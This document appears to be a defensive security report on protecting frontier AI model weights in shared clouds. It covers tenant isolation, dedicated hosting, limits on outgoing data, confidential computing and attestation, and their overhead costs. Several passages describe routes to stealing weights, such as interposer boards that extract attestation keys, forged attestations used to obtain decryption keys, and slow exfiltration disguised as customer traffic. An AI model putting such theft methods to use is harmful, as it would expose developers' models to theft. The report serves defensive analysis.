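The July 2026 intrusion fits this fairly well. The agents needed almost no effort to exploit other Hugging Face users' exposed logins, so n was below r. Without those logins, the agents would only have needed to open their own accounts, which anyone can do on Hugging Face, though that might have delayed them. Closing the flaws in how Hugging Face handled datasets would have helped far more, because it would have raised b for everyone.

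The Microsoft case offers slight evidence of the same thing. Microsoft told the Board that the hackers had studied its technology and used what they learned to bypass its security measures in test tenants. It is unclear who owned these tenants, but an attacker can rent one to practise on without involving a neighbour.

The argument is incomplete even on an open cloud, because a new account may be placed on any of thousands of machines, while some existing neighbour already shares a host with the victim. An attack that only works on the same host may be easier through that neighbour. This matters less if the attacker can keep renting machines until one is on the victim's host, and it doesn't matter for attacks on the control plane or other shared services.

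Outsiders cannot rent space on Microsoft's internal corporate network, but the hackers who later used the stolen key got into it in 2021 through a company that Microsoft had bought. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft believes that they had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a maker of networking technology, before Microsoft acquired the company in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a company login without detecting the compromise, and the hackers used the device to pose as a Microsoft employee.

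Affirmed's position resembled that of a company admitted to a closed cluster, although it was not a cloud tenant. The attackers could not buy access, so a newcomer's weak security was useful to them. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is linked to the signing key but has produced no specific evidence of a link.

A cluster reserved for a few vetted companies has the same weakness. Vetting keeps casual attackers out, but it also makes each member's login more worth stealing. OpenAI restricts its most permissive cybersecurity models to approved practitioners, and in April 2026 it announced that these users must log in with passkeys or physical security keys, according to IT Brew. The requirement makes sense because a stolen password would otherwise get an outsider past the vetting.

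**Shared identities and code.** Microsoft ran separate login systems for consumers and businesses. The business system replaced its signing keys automatically, but staff had to replace the consumer system's keys by hand. Microsoft stopped these manual replacements in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

A consumer key should have opened only consumer mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a common service that listed the valid keys for both its consumer and business systems, but it did not adequately update the software that its own programmers and its partners used to check those keys. As a result, some applications, including business mail, accepted either kind of key, which left business customers only as safe as the weaker consumer system.

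Of all these incidents, this one comes closest to weak security in one group of customers exposing another, although no consumer had been careless and Microsoft was responsible for both systems. The shared service lowered b in the formula, because once the hackers had the consumer key, they needed very little more to reach business accounts. Renting an account would not have given them that key. Support staff who can enter several tenants' accounts would create a similar link, since an attacker who took over one employee's login could reach all of those tenants.

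A provider may watch a new account more closely than one that has paid its bills for years. A thief who takes over an established account can hide among its owner's normal activity, which makes the account worth more to them than the price of renting a new one.

The clearest example is the theft of AI services. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who uses two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one using far fewer might go unnoticed. The promise of free replacement accounts suggests that AI companies catch many of the thieves. These reports do not show that old accounts draw less scrutiny than new ones. The thieves in them also exploit the victim's account without crossing into a neighbour's.

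A thief copying weights would face a similar choice between speed and concealment. Copying them slowly could take months, but the transfers might look like ordinary traffic in a busy AI company's account. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks hackers currently have their best chance of getting into company accounts unnoticed. Many companies are only beginning to work out how much they will use AI, so they have little idea what normal use looks like.

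## How far do isolation and dedicated hardware protect weights?

Cloud providers sell protections that would stop most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated between tenants. Running each tenant in a separate virtual machine confines an attacker who escapes from a container, and giving the developer sole use of a graphics card prevents other tenants from flipping bits on it. These protections are much less effective against a stolen administrator login or a fault in the provider's own management systems. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves, or keep its weights in a data centre built almost solely for that purpose, but both make it harder to serve ordinary customers.

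### Identity and permissions

An account's permissions are the first limit on an attacker who has opened or stolen it. Under the principle of least privilege, every person and program gets only the permissions its work requires. To protect model weights, RAND recommends restricting access by role and keeping a central inventory of models. The inventory helps because it is hard to restrict access to copies the developer has lost track of.

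Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a stricter rule that requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so one stolen password is not enough. The rule suits people better than programs, because the software that serves a model has to load the weights whenever a machine restarts, with nobody there to approve it. That software needs narrow permissions instead, ideally covering only one model. Unit 42's malicious model on Vertex AI could copy the customer's other models because its permissions were much broader.

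The developer writes these rules for its own accounts. *Isolate data from your own operators*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that the developer can even block its own administrators from accessing machines while they are running. On a managed platform, however, the provider sets many of the permissions for each job, and the customer may never see them.

### Virtual machines and containers

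If an attacker already runs code on the developer's host, the next barrier is the hypervisor. Amazon has described its hypervisor in detail. It is part of the Nitro System, which according to AWS (2024) underlies every type of virtual machine Amazon has launched since the start of 2018.

Nitro moves most of the provider's work off the processors that customers use. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes separate computers, called Nitro Cards, that handle the network, storage and management. The hypervisor on the main board does little more than divide processors, memory and devices between virtual machines. It has no networking software, no general file system and no way for anyone to log in, so an attacker who broke into it would find few tools for going further.

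Nitro also reduces what neighbours can learn from timing. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, most virtual machines keep the same processor cores and memory for as long as they run on a host. Two customers never use a core at the same time. On the cheaper "burstable" machines they may take turns, and the hypervisor clears what the previous customer left behind. Some machines still share the last-level cache, a larger store that serves many cores. A customer who rents half of a typical two-processor Intel server avoids sharing this cache too.

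Containers are not separated by virtual machines unless the provider adds them. Amazon's Firecracker software puts a small virtual machine around each container or function, and AWS reports that it can start the customer's code in 125 milliseconds and needs as little as 5 megabytes of extra memory. With so little overhead, providers have little reason to run different customers' containers side by side without virtual machines, at least for jobs on ordinary processors.

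Amazon has also begun to verify parts of the barrier mathematically. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory and devices. Amazon's proofs cover the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and show that no unauthorised party can read or change its private data. Unlike tests, which try a limited number of cases, the proofs hold in every case the mathematical model covers.

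The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and Rowhammer attacks break that assumption. The component is also available only on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, so developers whose accelerator servers use other processors cannot use it yet. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the service. According to AWS (2026), the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of its security claims. The review is some evidence that the design is sound, but it cannot show that Amazon runs every server as designed. The provider operates all of the isolation, while the tenant only chooses a service that offers it and, where it matters, a machine large enough to avoid sharing caches.

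### Whole and partitioned accelerators

Tenants in separate virtual machines can still share an accelerator. If the provider assigns the whole accelerator to one tenant, no other tenant can run programs on it at the same time, which eliminates the timing signals and Rowhammer attacks that depend on sharing.

Amazon at first offered only whole GPUs. One of its engineers, quoted by Cadence a few years ago, called sharing them "a hard problem" because the links between GPUs are very fast and no GPU was designed for several tenants. Nvidia has since built partitioning into some of its chips, but it is unclear how partitioning affects the newer Rowhammer attacks.

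Reserving whole accelerators costs the owner of a frontier model almost nothing extra, because the model already fills many of them. A company with a small fine-tuned model may need only a tenth of an accelerator and would have to pay for the unused capacity if it reserved a whole one, so it has more reason to share.

### Network partitions

An attacker who controls one machine will usually try to reach others. The developer can put the machines that hold weights in a separate network partition and let only a few named services connect to them. The provider's equipment enforces this restriction.

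On Amazon's servers, the Nitro Cards enforce the network rules separately from the processors that customers use, so a tenant who takes over the main board still cannot rewrite the rules. Recent cards also encrypt traffic between virtual machines, and AWS reports no loss of speed.

The fast links between accelerators are a weaker point. Links such as InfiniBand and NVLink are often unencrypted and poorly monitored, according to a list of risks by the security company Lava Labs, covered in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. Only the provider can partition these links, and a tenant has to trust that it has done so.

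### Stored weights and the developer's keys

Stored weights should be useless to anyone who copies the disk. The usual method is to encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key that stays in a key management service or a tamper-resistant device. To load the model, a machine must request the data key. The service checks whether the machine has permission, decrypts the key and records the request.

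How much this protects depends on who controls the master key:

- If the provider manages it, encryption mainly protects against lost or stolen disks.
- If the developer controls it within the provider's key service, the developer decides which accounts may use it, can read the log of requests and can withdraw permission. It still relies on the provider to run the key service honestly.
- If the developer keeps the master key on its own equipment outside the cloud, the provider cannot unlock a stored copy without asking. The developer must then keep that equipment running, because no machine can load the model while it is down.

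In all three cases, anyone who steals a login with permission to decrypt can read the weights. Withdrawing the key stops new copies from loading but does not affect a copy that a thief has already decrypted.

Nitro protects the keys for storage volumes well. They appear in readable form only inside the Nitro Cards, where according to AWS neither its staff nor code on the main processors can access them. But a model cannot ordinarily run on encrypted weights, so the card has to pass decrypted data to the host, and an attacker who controls the running host can take the weights without the keys. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting weights only inside a protected area. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a service that releases the key only after checking that area.

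### Cleaning a machine between tenants

A careful provider wipes local disks, main memory and accelerator memory before it rents a machine to someone else. It also has to check the main board's firmware. Guo and Tomlinson point out that accelerators, network cards and storage controllers have their own firmware, which the provider has to check too.

In 2019, IBM's cloud failed to undo a customer's change to a server's management chip after the customer left. Amazon's Nitro system guards against this failure in two ways. A security chip on the main board prevents the customer's processors from updating firmware, even when the customer rents the whole server without a hypervisor. The same chip also keeps the main processors from starting until the main Nitro Card has checked its own software and then the server's firmware. If the card finds a change in the software it runs first at startup,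 the server goes out of service before it can host another customer.

Only the provider can do this work or secure the hypervisor and the accelerator links, and a tenant can rarely verify any of it. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, observes that the NIST draft treats security as a duty shared by operators, users and model owners but puts more emphasis on operators. That seems reasonable for a shared cloud, where the developer directly controls only its permissions, network rules and perhaps keys.

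### Limits on outgoing data

All of these barriers are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. A limit on outgoing data is useful after they have failed, because it makes a stolen copy slow to remove. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is R bits per second, the transfer takes

t = 8 × S / R seconds,

because a byte has eight bits. One terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days.

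The formula also gives the maximum R for a chosen delay. If the developer wants the theft of a terabyte to take at least a year, R must be no more than about 250,000 bits per second.

An upload limit works however the attacker got in. If only 10 gigabytes have left a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. Estimates of how long a theft would take under such a limit are a best case for the defender because a thief may compress the weights first, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still ranks upload limits among the most effective defences. Anthropic introduced what it calls preliminary limits of this kind as part of a set of measures aimed at non-state attackers.

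**Customer traffic.** A company that serves many customers cannot choose such a low limit. Suppose that 100,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second, and that a token takes up four bytes. The service then sends

100,000 × 50 × 4 = 20 million bytes per second,

which is 160 megabits per second. A limit at that level would let a terabyte out in about 14 hours. The real limit has to be higher still, to cope with busy periods, and a thief could use the spare capacity at quiet times.

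A thief who used all of the capacity would cut off every customer, and somebody would surely notice. A thief who used 5% of it, or 8 megabits per second, would need about 12 days to copy the weights, and the transfer might pass for ordinary traffic. The limit therefore works best with monitoring that compares outgoing data with customers' requests.

The developer can also send less data. Text usually compresses much better than weights do. If compression cut the text in this example to a fifth of its size, the limit could drop to 32 megabits per second, and a thief using the entire connection would need almost three days to steal a terabyte. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sketches an arrangement in which the most capable model sends only a few bits at a time to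 a weaker model outside, which writes the full answer. It is unclear whether customers would accept the resulting answers.

A developer who rents cloud capacity does not own the equipment that would enforce a hard limit on outgoing data. It can restrict its own virtual network, but an attacker who controls the provider's systems might remove or bypass the restriction. The provider could impose a limit from outside, but the same cables carry traffic for many other tenants, some of whom have good reasons to send terabytes a day.

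The limit also has to surround the machines that hold the weights. If it applies only at the edge of the data centre, an attacker can copy the weights at full speed to another tenant's machines inside the centre. The developer also needs exceptions to the limit, because each new model has to reach every site that will serve it. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, infers from the regions where Claude is available that its weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If so, all three companies have to enforce the limits, and the developer has to add up how much data leaves all their sites.

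### Dedicated hosting

Dedicated hosting reserves a machine or cluster for one tenant, usually at a higher price. On Amazon's cloud, virtual machines from different customers may share a physical server by default, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances* explains. A Dedicated Instance runs on a server that no other account is using.

With dedicated hardware, the developer no longer shares the host or its accelerators with other customers. Attackers can't get onto the developer's server by renting capacity, however many accounts they open, and an escape from a container or even a virtual machine reaches only the developer's other workloads. Dedicated hardware is probably the most complete conventional protection against attacks that need a shared chip.

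Customers with Dedicated Instances cannot see or choose which server they get, so they still depend on the provider to remove anything earlier customers left on it. If the instance uses Amazon's network storage, that storage runs on hardware shared with other tenants, according to AWS.

The control plane also remains shared, though Amazon tries to limit what an attacker could do with it. A Nitro Card is the only gateway between a server and the control plane, and it checks and logs every command. Nitro's components wait for commands and never start outgoing connections, as AWS's *Passive communications design* describes. These measures don't stop an attacker who has a valid login for the developer's account, because the attacker's commands are then authorized.

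The security of the weights also depends on the provider's staff. AWS claims that none of its employees, however senior, can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, and its service terms restrict their access. The claim is more credible because the design also hinders Amazon's engineers, who cannot investigate a rare fault on the customer's machine and have to reproduce it on separate equipment. But Amazon writes and signs the software that blocks staff access and can update it while customers' machines are running, so the developer still has to trust whoever controls those updates.

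The provider also controls the building. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict controls on physical entry, but Amazon decides who is allowed in. Finally, a dedicated server contains the same processors, accelerators and firmware as a shared one, so it has any flaw that a supplier built into all of its chips.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a way to remove most of these remaining dependencies. It describes a building designed from the start to run trained models and protect them from the most capable states, which corresponds to SL5. RAND wants the whole system, from the overall concept down to the circuits, to have only the features it needs, whereas a developer on a normal cloud adds protections to general-purpose equipment.

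The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, so that a break-in at one does not open the others. Some of the connections are data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other only a sensor. Software cannot reverse the direction, so even an attacker who takes over the computers at both ends cannot send anything back.

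A diode is not enough on its own, because an inference centre has to let questions in and answers out, and a thief could try to hide weights in the answers. RAND therefore also relies on formally verified rules for exchanges between partitions. Amazon applies similar methods to part of one hypervisor, while RAND would apply them to all the components that most need to be trustworthy. This is more practical when the components are small and fixed, because proofs become much harder as software grows and changes.

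RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. A model in such a centre could not freely search the web or use a customer's online tools. Engineers could not install faster serving software every week, and repairs would probably take longer. A company that sells to millions of people and constantly updates its service could hardly work this way, though it might keep one especially dangerous model there for a few approved users.

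The centre would also do nothing for checkpoints left behind on an ordinary training cluster.

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. It now believes that proven technologies are enough to build an SL5 data centre for running models, and it urges governments and companies to begin detailed design and prototyping. Until someone builds one, its running costs and its resistance to a serious attack will remain estimates.

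## What does confidential computing add, and where does it fail?

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, but ordinary arithmetic does not work on encrypted numbers. If encryption turns a weight of 0.01 into random-looking bits, multiplying those bits by an input produces nonsense. Special encryption schemes allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a large language model. The weights therefore have to be decrypted for use, and anyone who controls the host can read them in its main memory, on the link to the accelerator and in the accelerator's memory.

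Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and the accelerator blocks the rest of the host from accessing its memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide the processor protection on servers, and Nvidia has offered the accelerator protection since its H100. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked the adoption of confidential computing fourth in importance among possible improvements to AI security.

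### One launch, step by step

A developer may want to run its model on a provider's machine without letting the provider read the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the usual arrangement, which is roughly as follows.

1. The developer builds and signs the software image for the virtual machine. It encrypts the weights, gives the decryption key to a key broker (a service that hands out keys) and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the key. The encrypted weights can then go into the provider's ordinary storage.
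2. The provider switches the accelerator to confidential mode and starts the protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the software.
3. The virtual machine asks for the key, and the broker replies with a random number that it uses only once. The processor and the accelerator then each produce an attestation, a signed statement of which chip and software are running. Each attestation includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
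4. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the makers have not revoked the certificates, and that the hashes match the policy. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* insists that the system must "fail closed", meaning that any mismatch stops the release of the key.
5. The broker encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
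6. The accelerator cannot read that memory directly. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again, with a temporary key that it shares with the accelerator, and places them in an unprotected buffer. The accelerator fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.
7. The model runs. Prompts and answers cross the same encrypted link, and if the model fills several accelerators, they encrypt what they send each other.

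Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced how an H100 accelerator handles attestation in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives its signing key from that secret and its firmware. The chip's attestation contains 64 records of firmware and settings, which the checking software compares with reference values from Nvidia.

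Attestation checks are quick. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 attestations of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 together took an average of about 1.2 seconds each. A real launch would take a little longer, because the broker in the test ran on the same machine and skipped some checks it did not yet support for this hardware.

### What the developer still has to trust

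The developer no longer has to trust the provider's hypervisor but must trust the chip makers. A flaw in their designs or firmware, or the loss of their signing keys, can undo the protection. Nvidia also runs the services that list revoked certificates and supply the reference values. Gu and colleagues complain that much of Nvidia's firmware and software is closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the system.

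Whoever controls the key broker can release the key to any machine. If the provider runs the broker, the developer must again trust the provider. EnclaveX runs the broker inside protected hardware too, so the developer can demand an attestation from the broker before handing over the key.

Finally, the developer has to trust the code inside the protected virtual machine. An attestation identifies that code but does not show that it is safe. If a bug in the serving software lets an attacker take it over with a malicious request, the attacker can read the weights inside the protected area.

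The code may also be designed to give people access. Many providers manage containers with Kubernetes, a program that schedules them across a cluster. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running container, even in a confidential virtual machine. The processor's protection against the hypervisor doesn't prevent this, because the software inside the virtual machine accepts the administrator's command.

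EnclaveX counters this by measuring the application separately before giving the key to it alone, and by disabling the functions that copy a program's memory. The extra check takes about 0.015 seconds. A developer that writes its own image could also leave out the remote command line.

### Weight Custody Manifest

These checks matter even more when weights move from the developer's servers to a customer's. A contract can forbid the customer to copy the model, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it there. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique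 says that existing products protect the customer's data, while the new standard "protects the model from the customer".

The exchange between machine and broker is much like the one above. The standard would mainly save each developer from designing its own format for the conditions and building its own broker. It also lets the developer withdraw access later, though only to copies that are still encrypted.

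OPAQUE published 91 tests along with the specification, which is still a developer preview. The tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that a program follows the standard, but not that a particular server protects weights.

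OPAQUE reports that it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company itself, and a developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing range from zero to more than 50%. The table gives the main results. A B200 is an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200.

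| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taking turns | Throughput 45–70% higher without protection |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), short prompts and answers | Throughput overhead of 63% for one request at a time, 35% for 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3 (8 billion), standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
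| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5 (72 billion), modified software | Median 1.2% over ten prompt and answer lengths, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), answers of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 11–13%, or 24% in one test with an 8-bit format |

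**Loading.** Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, come from the University of Murcia and IBM Research. Their H100 could hold only one model at a time, so it had to swap models whenever it turned to requests for another one. A throughput 45% to 70% higher without protection means that switching protection on cost between

1 − 1/1.45 ≈ 31% and 1 − 1/1.70 ≈ 41%.

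With a 40-second deadline, the system answered 50% of requests in time with protection and 70% without. With an 80-second deadline, it answered over 90% in time either way. The team traced the loss mainly to loading models, because every swap sends an entire model through the encrypted link.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found the same bottleneck on newer hardware. In one test, data reached a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. Suppose a terabyte of weights is spread evenly over eight accelerators, so that each loads 125 gigabytes. If all eight load at once at these speeds, loading takes about

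125 / 3.5 ≈ 36 seconds instead of 125 / 51.6 ≈ 2.4 seconds.

A service that loads a model once and runs it for days would hardly notice. A platform that constantly swaps small models would.

**Running.** The H200 figures show that protection can be expensive even without swapping. Asad and Grunseid explain why. While a model writes an answer, the processor sends the accelerator many small instructions for every token, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test a single step took about 185 instructions, which should add

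185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which fits the formula well. The formula also explains why the relative overhead shrinks when an accelerator handles many requests together, because each step then takes longer while the added time stays about the same.

Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. In a stripped-down test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

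The standard software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the accelerator starts on the next one. In confidential mode the accelerator also had to wait for this copy, and its utilisation fell from 74% to 57% at the highest load. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the loss on a single accelerator. This change was not yet standard in the serving software they tested, so a company that only switches on confidential mode may well see a loss of a third.

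Encryption reduces the bandwidth between accelerators by 10% to 18%, and software cannot recover the loss. The overall slowdown depends on how much data the accelerators exchange. They exchange a lot while processing the prompt and less while generating the answer, so encryption slows requests with short answers the most. Training requires constant exchange, which explains why encryption slows it more than inference.

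The low figures deserve some caution because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the overhead is low. But their method is good: they ran each pair of tests on the same machine and changed only the confidential mode. They also published their bad results. EnclaveX has commercial authors too, from Scontain and the cloud provider STACKIT, working with TU Dresden. They found no measurable slowdown from their own software, and the high overhead in the table comes from the Intel and Nvidia protections underneath it.

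All of the Blackwell tests ran on one server. Accelerators in different servers often exchange data without going through the processor, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocked this on the tested hardware. Many large services process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which depends on fast transfers between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that arrangement. Eight B200s have 8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, so a terabyte of weights would fit in one server, but the largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters. An overhead of 1% to 3% is therefore plausible for a well-tuned service on a single server, but it has not been shown for the largest services.

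### What the host can still see and disturb

None of these benchmarks tested whether the protection works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined this by intercepting the traffic between a protected virtual machine and an H100, and identified six paths along which data travels.

On the path for management commands, Nvidia encrypts the commands but leaves their labels readable. Someone who controls the host can see when the virtual machine issues commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. On another path, the time a transfer takes hints at its size. Researchers also tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers from the host. Confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not fully explained publicly what those values mean.

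Gu and colleagues did not extract any weights. However, they could not fully check how weights travel to the accelerator, because the Nvidia software that sends them is closed-source. They could only reason that this software ought to encrypt the weights. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels and making transfer times less revealing.

The processor is probably a weaker point than the accelerator. All the weights pass through the protected virtual machine, so a break-in there makes the accelerator's defences largely irrelevant. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in AMD's protection and four of flaws in Intel's. Some of these flaws needed firmware updates, and attestation helps only if the developer's policy rejects machines without those updates.

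Several of the studies use side channels. A hostile hypervisor can measure these more easily than a neighbouring tenant can, because it decides when the protected virtual machine runs and can interrupt it repeatedly. Nvidia disables precise timers and profiling tools on the accelerator in confidential mode to make such measurements harder, but EnclaveX excludes side channels from the attacks it promises to stop.

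A side channel is usually far too slow to extract a large model's weights, but confidential computing gives the attacker a much smaller target, the encryption key. A 256-bit key is about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights. An attacker who already has the encrypted weights from the provider's storage needs only the key to decrypt them.

### Physical attacks on memory

Help Net Security explains that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. This limits Weight Custody Manifest and every other system of this kind. Researchers showed in 2025 that extracting a key can be cheap.

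They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Server processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values. The processors also do not notice when someone puts back an old encrypted value. Three attacks exploited these weaknesses:

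- Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses after the server had started. It worked on older DDR4 memory. It exposed data protected by Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and defeated the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only listened to DDR4 memory. It recovered the key with which an SGX server signs its attestations.
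- TEE.fail, also involving Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the listening to the DDR5 memory of newer servers, with equipment costing under $1,000. It recovered secret keys from machines protected by TDX and SEV-SNP, including Intel attestation keys. The researchers could then make an unprotected Nvidia workload look protected.

For all three, the attacker must open the server to fit the board and also needs considerable control over its software. A neighbour who rents a virtual machine doesn't have this access, but a technician at the provider might, as might someone who tampers with a server before delivery.

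Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical security can reduce the risk. These replies describe the products fairly, but they leave a developer that bought confidential computing to avoid depending on the data centre's staff still depending on them for physical security. They are also hard to reconcile with EnclaveX, which assumes an attacker who can probe memory.

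An attacker can use an attestation key extracted from one server to steal weights stored on another. They could extract the key from a server they own, copy the encrypted weights from the provider, and send the broker a forged attestation to request the decryption key. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel processor would release the decryption key. The broker could instead accept only listed processors, but the developer would then rely on the provider to keep the list accurate and the listed machines physically secure.

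Hardware that resists tampering would be a more thorough solution. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights

The interposers read the host's main memory, but the accelerator's memory also holds the weights. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted there, but Gu and colleagues explain that an accelerator needs readable weights to use them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) also find, in *CloakLM*, that Nvidia's confidential mode restricts access to this memory without encrypting it. Probing memory inside an accelerator's package is difficult and could easily destroy the chip, so Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis.

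CloakLM, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a software defence against attackers who get hold of this raw data. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and stores each in one continuous stretch of memory, which makes a stolen copy easy to piece together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them in 2-megabyte blocks. It also sends useless traffic over the link to the accelerator to slow anyone copying memory over it.

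The team tested it on Nvidia L40S cards, which have no part in the confidential mode described above. Without CloakLM, it reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it failed in the same time even with 64 megabytes. Those 64 megabytes consist of 32 blocks, which can be arranged in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

Nobody can try that many orders. But the blocks are still readable, and an attacker who could tell from the numbers which blocks belong together would not have to try every order. Jain and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they simulated the listening attack on the link instead of building the equipment. They aim to make theft more expensive, and acknowledge that determined attackers may find a way around the defence.

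CloakLM caused no measurable slowdown while the models ran. The useless traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and the scattering took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. For comparison, the team cites a slowdown of 10% to 20% for confidential computing, which is higher than the best Blackwell results but lower than the H200 ones.

Confidential computing assumes that the hypervisor and operating system may be hostile, whereas CloakLM trusts them completely. An administrator who controls the host could look up where CloakLM has put each block, so CloakLM cannot replace confidential computing on a cloud whose operator the developer distrusts. It might help on accelerators without a confidential mode, or as an extra obstacle for someone who reads accelerator memory directly.

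### Which threats it reduces

Confidential computing adds a second barrier against co-tenants. Another customer who escapes from a container and takes over the host still can't read the developer's encrypted memory or get into the accelerator. This would probably have stopped the flaws in Nvidia's container toolkit from exposing weights, provided that each tenant had its own protected virtual machine. Tenants whose containers share one such machine get no protection from each other. Confidential computing also makes a stolen cloud login less useful, because the broker releases the key only to software that its policy approves. A thief whose login can change that policy can get around this. Dedicated hosting keeps other customers off the host, so a developer worried only about them may not need confidential computing.

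Confidential computing most reduces the threat from the provider's administrators. Under conventional isolation, the developer relies largely on the provider's word that staff cannot read the developer's memory. Attestation replaces part of that trust with evidence from the chip makers. For this to work, the image must give administrators no way in, and the developer must keep the key broker outside the provider's control. Even then, an administrator can switch the machine off, because confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

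Confidential computing helps least against someone with physical access. It protects against a thief who pulls out a memory module or listens to the link between processor and accelerator, but the interposer attacks show that someone with about $1,000 of equipment and enough time at the server can do much more. Locked racks, cameras and vetted technicians are still necessary, and in a large cloud data centre the provider supplies them. If the server is in the customer's own building, as Weight Custody Manifest allows, the customer may control the locks and cameras, and the developer then has to rely on the customer for protection against the customer.

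## Why might tenants and providers spend too little on security?

A company decides how much to spend on security by weighing the price against its own expected losses. But part of the harm from a breach falls on others, which economists call an externality. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. A company that ignores the harm to others will usually spend less than would be best for everyone.

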